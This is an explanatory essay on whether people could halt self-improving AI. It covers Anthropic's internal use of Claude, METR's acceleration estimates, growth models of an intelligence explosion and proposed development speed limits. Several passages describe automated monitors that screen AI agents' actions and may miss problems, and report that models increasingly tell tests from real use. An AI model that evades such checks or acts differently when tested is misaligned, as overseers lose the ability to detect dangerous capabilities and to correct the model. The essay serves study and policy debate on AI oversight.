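# Whether people can still halt self-improving AI, for a time or for good

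## What does it mean to halt a self-improving AI?

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a halt means any deliberate stop to AI development or to an AI system already running. The subject became practical in 2026, when leading AI companies reported that their own systems were doing a growing share of the work to build their successors, and some of those companies' leaders warned publicly that the process could get beyond their control. It is hard to say whether anyone could still stop "it", partly because the word can refer to a program running on some chips, a file of numbers, one company's research or a whole industry.

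### How a company builds and uses a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developing one starts with research, in which people, and increasingly AI systems, run small experiments to find out which changes to the design, data or training method are worth trying at full scale. In initial training, the developer then feeds a huge amount of text and other data through the model on many thousands of specialised chips. After each batch, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions get slightly better. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run a copy. Compute is the computing power developers need for experiments, training and inference, which is the running of a finished model to produce answers or actions.

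After initial training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and behaviours, a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model use more compute to work out an answer, though bigger initial training runs still help. Banning only large training runs would therefore allow some progress to continue.

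AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). A model used internally can help with both. This is how AI feeds back into AI development, and it doesn't require releasing the model to the public.

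In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declared its Mythos model too powerful for public release, as Tom's Hardware recounted, but its staff were using an early version. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams that March, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate such gains. But even a much smaller gain would mean that the model was speeding up work on its successors while the public had no access to it. In September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, proposed that the whole industry limit public access in a similar way. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but said that companies could withhold new capabilities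 from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would not interrupt the research.

### The self-improvement loop

The idea that machines might build better machines goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Writers now usually say superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field.) Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those could do the same,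 and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good did not offer this as a reason to stop. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a sentence quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he writes that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation. Whether people could stop a machine that did not cooperate is a separate question.

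Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and the idea of a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly, each improvement helping it make the next. The term is now used more loosely. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas today's systems only help with parts of the work of improving AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who describes a spectrum. At one end, AI models make the arithmetic on chips more efficient or write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a future model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls that extreme "full RSI" and thinks that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to in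 the near future.

Even within one company, "recursive self-improvement" has been used to mean different things. In June, Anthropic used it for the extreme case and wrote that AI had not reached it. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used it for the whole dynamic and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei did believe that progress had sped up over the summer, but part of the apparent jump comes from the change in definition. Using two terms avoids this confusion. The self-improvement loop is the cycle, already running, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor with no human involvement, has not happened.

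In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Today, a model mostly helps to produce a different, later model, through a company's code, chips, experiments and staff, rather than rewriting its own weights as it runs. Salvaggio argues that each piece of automation is only as good as the particular substitute for human judgement that someone has installed at that point, and therefore doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. Because the process also depends on data centres, training runs and paid staff, there are several points at which people could interrupt it.

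### Four things people could halt

The smallest thing to halt is one running system, such as a training run or a group of AI agents working on a task. Halting it means ending the process on the chips where it runs. The saved weights remain, so somebody can restart it a minute later.

Halting a model is a bigger job, because one model can run as thousands of copies at once. Someone would have to stop every copy and keep anyone from starting another. While all the copies sit on the developer's own servers, that is a task for one organisation. If the weights leak, or if the developer publishes them, it becomes very hard, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out. (All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt.)

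A company's programme includes all its experiments, training runs, internal use and releases, and the company can stop some of these without stopping the others. Anthropic did this in November 2026. It paused the general release of new frontier models, pushed back the full internal deployment of one, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which it may not use a newly trained model to build that model's successor.

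These measures may have very different effects on the loop. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week training delay, with research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The 14-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty, and Lifland suspects that the one for the training delay is a little low. The difference is plausible because AI systems continue doing research during the training delay, whereas the waiting period keeps the newest and most capable systems out of that research.

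The broadest kind of halt would stop frontier AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Halt" to mean a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. Its "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments order such a moratorium on demand. Governments could build the Off Switch and never use it. The restrictions might have to cover post-training and inference as well as training, since limits on training come too late if dangerous models already exist. Barnett and colleagues see compute as the main point of control. The most advanced chips come from a few dozen factories, and inspectors can count chips and visit the buildings that house them. Research into better algorithms is harder to monitor, and governments might have to restrict that too.

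Being able to halt one company's work does not mean being able to halt the whole field. Anthropic says that a single company, itself included, could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company is in front.

### Slowing, stopping and for how long

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei explained in the September essay that model training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align their models (get them to behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Press coverage soon blurred this distinction, as when a Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the same appeal as a call for a pause in the technology's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible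 and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

A temporary halt ends on a set date. An open letter in 2023 asked for a halt of six months, while one plan that Barnett and colleagues review would prevent superintelligence for two decades. A conditional halt ends only when stated conditions hold. Barnett and Scher's moratorium, for example, would last until the field had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades of research. A permanent halt, such as an outright ban with no route to repeal, is meant to last forever.

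A halt can have both an end date and conditions. Anthropic's training delay runs until January 2027, but the company will extend it if its progress on safety and security falls short. A conditional halt is in effect permanent if nobody can meet its conditions. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who judges whether those conditions are met.

### Approving a step and watching it

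A human in the loop is a person who must approve a step before it goes ahead. A monitor only watches the step or reviews it afterwards. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether from overload, doubt or absence, because only a process that needs approval then stops. Amodei wants every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators are monitors. Under the September plan, they verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models, but have no veto.

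An approver can also gradually become a monitor without any change in the rules. At Anthropic, AI systems now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes. Human reviewers under that pressure may begin to approve changes without understanding them, in which case their approval would still be formally required but would stop few changes.

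### Four abilities that any halt needs

Barnett and Scher describe their Off Switch as the ability to monitor, evaluate and, if necessary, enforce. Enforcement is worth splitting in two, because stopping something and keeping it stopped are different problems. That gives four abilities: noticing the danger, deciding to halt, acting on the decision, and maintaining the halt.

Noticing a dangerous capability has become harder in at least one respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release tests may miss such a capability. Deciding to halt requires a person or body with the authority to order it, and some agreement on what would justify it.

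Halting a self-improving AI requires tools that work. Barnett and colleagues graded the possible tools for a worldwide halt in 2025. They saw no technological hurdle to inspecting data centres or shutting chip factories, but mechanisms inside chips that could enforce limits on use had no working prototypes. In a television interview reported by Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car that has a gas pedal and no brake, which is a little too bleak a description of the worldwide case. Halting a single running system also raises the question of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down.

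Maintaining a halt depends on verification, which means checking that other parties are keeping to the agreement. Anthropic observes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. A halt also depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks it would need to reach a dangerous capability. If that time is short, the others may learn of the breach too late to respond.

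Combining the four targets with the four abilities gives sixteen questions, and their answers can differ. A company that wants to stop its own training run can do it at once. It is harder to recognise a reason to stop, and to stay stopped while competitors continue. If a model's weights have leaked, everyone may see the danger and agree on what to do but have no way to reach all the copies. Governments could agree on a worldwide halt, order it and carry it out, but the halt could still fail within a few years because one of them had kept a data centre hidden.

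## How much of AI development do people still direct?

If AI development needed people at every step, halting it would be fairly easy, because the work would stop if they stopped working. The best public evidence on how much it still needs them comes almost entirely from Anthropic. By late 2026, its Claude models were writing nearly all of the company's code and leading about a quarter of its research and development (R&D), while people still chose the goals.

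### Code and productivity

The most widely quoted figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Anthropic put it at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. The company's leaders had estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code that the company could trace to Claude. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September.

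These figures are about typing. An engineer who asks for a change, reads what Claude writes and accepts it is still directing the work.

The volume of code is a worse measure. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the October filing puts the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter. Even if the two figures use slightly different averages, it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months. Anthropic thinks even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In 2025, an author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that AI lets people easily generate lots of code with very little value, and guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive.

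Staff estimates are much higher. The median in Anthropic's March poll was about four times the output, and by October users of its best internal model were reporting around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The October numbers came from informal polls on the company's Slack chat that people answered with little effort. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It might be better to ask fewer people, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests seeking out employees who have thought hard about the question, even though they would be unrepresentative.

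### The 26% estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure whether people or AI were leading AI development. The index is based on a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task, but a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

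Anthropic applied the scale to internal work records, including Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. A version of Claude graded the work and people checked the results, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. In August, 26% of the work reached level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% reached at least level 3. No area that Anthropic measured reached level 5.

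The method has several weaknesses. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and it built the scale to rate over sixty kinds of research task, so applying it to chat messages takes further judgement. Claude was also grading work that it had partly done itself. Anthropic acknowledges that risk and the lack of any standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records may also miss some human direction, such as when two researchers agree on an experiment over lunch and don't mention it on Slack. The rise since February is probably more informative than the level, if the grading stayed consistent.

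A quarter of the work is also different from a quarter of the decisions, because someone still has to pose the problem in a level 4 task. Anthropic's own experiments give mixed evidence on how well Claude would pose problems. In one, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

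The other experiment tested smaller choices. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So Claude was getting better at correcting researchers' mistakes, but it would have been a poor replacement for them when they were choosing well.

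### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings at length and reports that the staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

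METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest public support is an index of combined benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including unreleased models affects the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7 times.

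METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. If both central estimates are right and the causes are additive, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 2 times.

This is far below the 12 times that staff reported, but both could be roughly true. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes tasks that used to take about 55% of working time 12 times as fast, and the rest take as long as before, overall speed doubles, because the other 45% plus a twelfth of the 55% comes to about half the original time. Even if AI did its part instantly, overall speed would rise only to about 2.2 times unless Anthropic also sped up the remaining 45%. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms,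 compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and it may overstate progress on tasks that Chan and Huamani call "messy" in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could already be pushing the rate above METR's figure.

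Readers cannot check much of this for themselves and have to take the 80% figure largely on METR's word. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the report harder to check, but argued, reasonably, that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

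METR's second finding matters more for a halt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that has promised to act at a threshold can therefore cross it without anyone outside knowing, and perhaps without being sure itself.

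No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI or Google. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its goal of having a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Anthropic has proposed that all frontier developers regularly publish the same measurements. Until they do, nobody outside the other companies can tell whether Anthropic is typical.

### Which decisions are halting points

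Some of the decisions people still make at AI companies are halting points, meaning that the work stops if nobody makes them, but others are not.

| Decision | What happens if nobody makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing research goals | Current projects continue |
| Allocating compute | Work stops only when existing allocations run out |
| Starting a large training run | No new model appears |
| Allowing a new model to do research | Research continues with older models |
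| Merging a code change | That change stays out of the shared code |
| Releasing a model to the public | Research continues inside the company |

Choosing goals gives people the most influence over the direction of research, but it is a weak way to stop research because agents that already have a goal can keep proposing experiments. Deciding whether to start a large training run gives people a much better way to stop it. These runs are rare, expensive and need a deliberate commitment of chips, so senior people can give each one proper attention. The same goes for deciding whether to let a new model do research, the step that Anthropic's waiting period delays.

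Control of compute is the most powerful of these, because withdrawing it also stops agents in the middle of their work. Companies can also use it to control the pace of development. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, and managers could raise that share without stopping anything. However, compute is a halting point in the strict sense only if allocations expire. Otherwise, agents keep their chips until a person notices a problem and takes them away.

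### When approval becomes nominal

Approving code changes is the most frequent of these decisions, and growth in output undermines it most easily. Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed one hour to review an engineer's daily output. Reviewing eight times as much would take eight hours, and 45 times as much would take 45 hours. If each engineer could spare four hours a day for review, they could properly read half of the code in the first case and about 9% in the second. They could still approve all of it, but in the second case they would have to read more than eleven times as fast as before. The one hour is an assumption, but even if the review took only fifteen minutes in 2024, 45 times the output would need more than eleven hours of review a day.

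Having people approve what agents do as they work is even less practical. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If people spent ten seconds approving each decision, Anthropic would need about 17,000 full-time staff.

Software has replaced people in checking AI agents' individual actions. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitor misses a lot. A second system looks at the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which selects about 50 for a person to read.

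Besides lacking time, people tend to accept what an automated system recommends and overlook what it fails to flag, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events when the aid did not prompt them, and they followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

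Reviewing software is different from watching simulated dials, but the conditions are similar because Claude is now right so often that careful checking seldom finds an error. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and takes this as evidence that the code is getting better. The code probably is getting better, but growing complacency would produce the same trend. One employee described days when everything breaks, they can't tell why, and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

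There is a decent argument for letting Claude do some of the reviewing. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old code changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on its website. But a reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots, and would be least useful against a flaw that all the models have.

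Requiring a person to approve every merge has some value for a halt even if the approval is nominal, because the company can start refusing all merges tomorrow. But without real review, it can no longer identify the change that should have made it stop.

### Routine automation and self-improvement

AI has helped build AI for years. Krystal Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks where ordinary AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins, and which configurations need more protection. The configuration matters because two companies could both have AI write 90% of their code and still be in very different positions.

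One of Anthropic's regular tests illustrates the difference between routine automation and full self-improvement. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model achieved a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was achieving about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude's work here is superhuman, but it is still routine automation because people chose the target and wrote the checks that the code has to pass. It would become full self-improvement if Claude decided what to speed up, wrote the checks itself and put the result into the training of its successor, all without needing anyone's approval. A safeguard would do the most good at the last of those steps, where a change passes from one model to the next.

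Salvaggio doubts that today's systems are on the way there. Developers train models heavily on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, so the models improve most at those. Copies of a model also tend to converge on the same ideas, but research needs a variety of ideas. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents tackled questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. The researchers graded the agents' attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not adjust to feedback and persisted with approaches that were obviously failing.

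This is good evidence that AI could not have taken over the whole of AI research in 2026, and METR's findings fit with it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But the doubling in speed happened while people were in charge and the models lacked good research judgement. Anthropic's explanation is that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude can do the fixing, each researcher can direct far more work.

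In Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, dismisses Anthropic's call for an option to pause as "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of its stock market debut. A company about to go public might also exaggerate what its AI can do, and most of the figures above come from Anthropic. The staff polls probably do exaggerate. But METR complained that the public risk report made the acceleration look smaller than it was, which is hard to explain as hype. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

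If Salvaggio is right about research judgement, a halt is easier. A company could stop most of the loop by telling a few hundred researchers to stop setting goals, and the agents would soon run out of useful things to do. If Claude's choices of what to try next keep improving as they did between November 2025 and April 2026, stopping the researchers will no longer be enough, and the company will also have to take away the agents' compute.

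## How much time would people have to react?

How long people would have to stop AI-driven research depends largely on whether it keeps getting faster. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the pace stayed there, people would have about half as long as before to respond to each advance, and they could plan for that. If each advance also made the next one come sooner, the time to respond would keep shrinking.

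*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" for both of these cases and for a third in which the gains quickly fizzle out. People have a limited time to react only if progress keeps accelerating.

### The growth model

Most of the argument is about a software intelligence explosion, meaning extremely fast AI progress from better algorithms and data, without more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a growth model from economics in which researchers keep finding new ideas, but ideas get harder to find. The model starts from the point where AI can do all AI research and development, which no company has reached.

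"Software" here means how much useful AI work a company can get from a given set of chips. The key quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. If r is 1, each software doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time and the pace stays constant. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 of the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long as the last, so progress slows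 down even though AI does all the research.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total.

| r | Research for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for all doublings if the first takes 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
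| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 29 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 15 months |

Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so their assumptions allow for both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration. Their full model also includes an initial jump in speed when full automation begins, a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, because they duplicate each other's work, and a limit on how efficient software can become. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

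### Chips and experiments

The calculation above counts only researchers, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers halves the compute each one has to test ideas. In the extreme case where experiments are the only thing limiting research, adding researchers does not speed it up.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, address two versions of this objection: training an AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so they think companies could make both progressively faster. This argument works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if ideas have to be tested at the scale of the newest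 models, because a company that makes training twice as efficient may use the saving to train a bigger model and wait just as long for it.

Data could also be a constraint. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy goals into metrics and data that a model can't game. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered her and other sceptics in November 2026 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026). He describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, and an AI that can do the work of machine learning researchers could make those improvements too. This weakens the objection for initial training, but much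 less where data has to come from slow contact with the world, as in medicine.

Later that month, Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil described the disputed idea as AIs using a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed real-world data so much more efficiently that the feedback continues for many orders of magnitude before it dies out. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of work is 2040.

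Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives odds between theirs but a shorter deadline. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development didn't slow down. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more reserved in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers it less clear how much that would speed up AI capabilities.

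The question of bottlenecks is unsettled, but the disagreement matters less for a halt than it might seem. Erdil is the sceptic here, and even a 10% chance within three years is high enough that governments should decide in advance what they would do.

### A thirty-month example

Suppose the first software doubling takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, for an r of just under 1.5. Six months is a plausible starting point. Fist and colleagues say that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity, though that is a different measure from software efficiency.

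The doublings take 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.84 and so on, which adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, so any number of doublings would fit within that time. No real process would go through infinitely many, since software must reach some limit. But ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and the tenth would come in month 27, with the eleventh less than three weeks later.

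The process also looks slow for a long time. Almost half of the thirty months pass during the first three doublings, when an observer could reasonably think there is plenty of time.

People would have to notice the acceleration, decide to halt, and act. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how long the first step takes. METR had the company's cooperation and internal data, but after eleven weeks it was still unsure whether the speed-up was 1.3 times or 3 times.

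Deciding could take much longer. Another eleven weeks passed between Amodei's first appeal to slow down and an outline of possible legislation, which is still far from a law. In the US, an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says that 60 votes are probably within reach, but that President Trump opposes binding rules and an override would be hard at today's level of concern.

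Estimates differ on how fast a government could act once it had decided to. According to a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, the US government could already require American companies to pace AI development, with little setup time. Fist and colleagues say that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible to implement without preparation now. Both could be right, because a crude order to stop needs less setup than a plan that moves resources from risky research to safer work.

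Suppose, fairly optimistically, that people need three months to notice, six to decide and three to act. If they start at the beginning of the example, software becomes about five times as efficient before the halt takes effect. If they start after the third doubling, it becomes more than a hundred times as efficient in the twelve months they need. If they start after month 18, the example's thirty months end before they finish.

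### The proposed speed limit

Amodei's "speed limit" of November 2026 is meant to stop progress from running away like this. It would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative site, the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a government agency could lengthen it substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work.

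Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much weaker because it applies only to a model that advances the frontier, and the company may still use that model for safety and security work. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

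Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that companies put development speed limits into their own safety policies. In September, Amodei raised the possibility of an international speed limit on self-improving AI, but ranked it among the hardest agreements to reach with China, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

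Amodei's speed limit doesn't strictly keep humans in the loop, though he presents it as a way to do so. When the wait runs out, the company may use the model even if nobody has understood it, unless an agency has used its separate power to block it. Forethought's older proposal went further. It also asked for a responsible third party to sign off on any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly, so the rapid improvement couldn't go ahead without that approval.

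### Adding a wait to the example

If each doubling produces one new model and the company has to wait before starting the next, n doublings take 30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months plus n waits. The first term never exceeds 30 months, but the waits add up without limit, so the thirty-month bound no longer holds. The table gives the total in months, counting 60 days as two months and 90 as three.

| Software doublings | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
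| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 35 |
| 10 | 27 | 31 | 47 | 57 |
| 20 | 30 | 39 | 70 | 90 |
| 40 | 30 | 48 | 110 | 150 |

For the twelve-month response that starts after the third doubling, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of software doublings before the halt takes effect from almost seven to two.

But removing the thirty-month bound is not enough to make the process safe. With a 14-day wait, software could eventually double in efficiency 26 times a year, making it 67 million times as efficient. With a 90-day wait, it could double about four times a year, making it about 16 times as efficient. Both waits remove the bound, but only the 90-day wait leaves people time to act.

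### Older models keep working

These figures also depend on the generous assumption that all capability research stops during each wait. Neither Anthropic's rule nor Amodei's proposal requires this. Only the new model has to wait, and the company can keep using its older ones.

This changes the result a good deal. In the example, the new model needs 4.8 months for the second doubling, and the old one, which works half as fast, would need 9.6. During a 90-day wait the old model does just under a third of the work, and the new model then does the rest in 3.3 months. The doubling takes 6.3 months in all, so the 90-day wait delays it by only a month and a half. A 14-day wait delays it by about a week.

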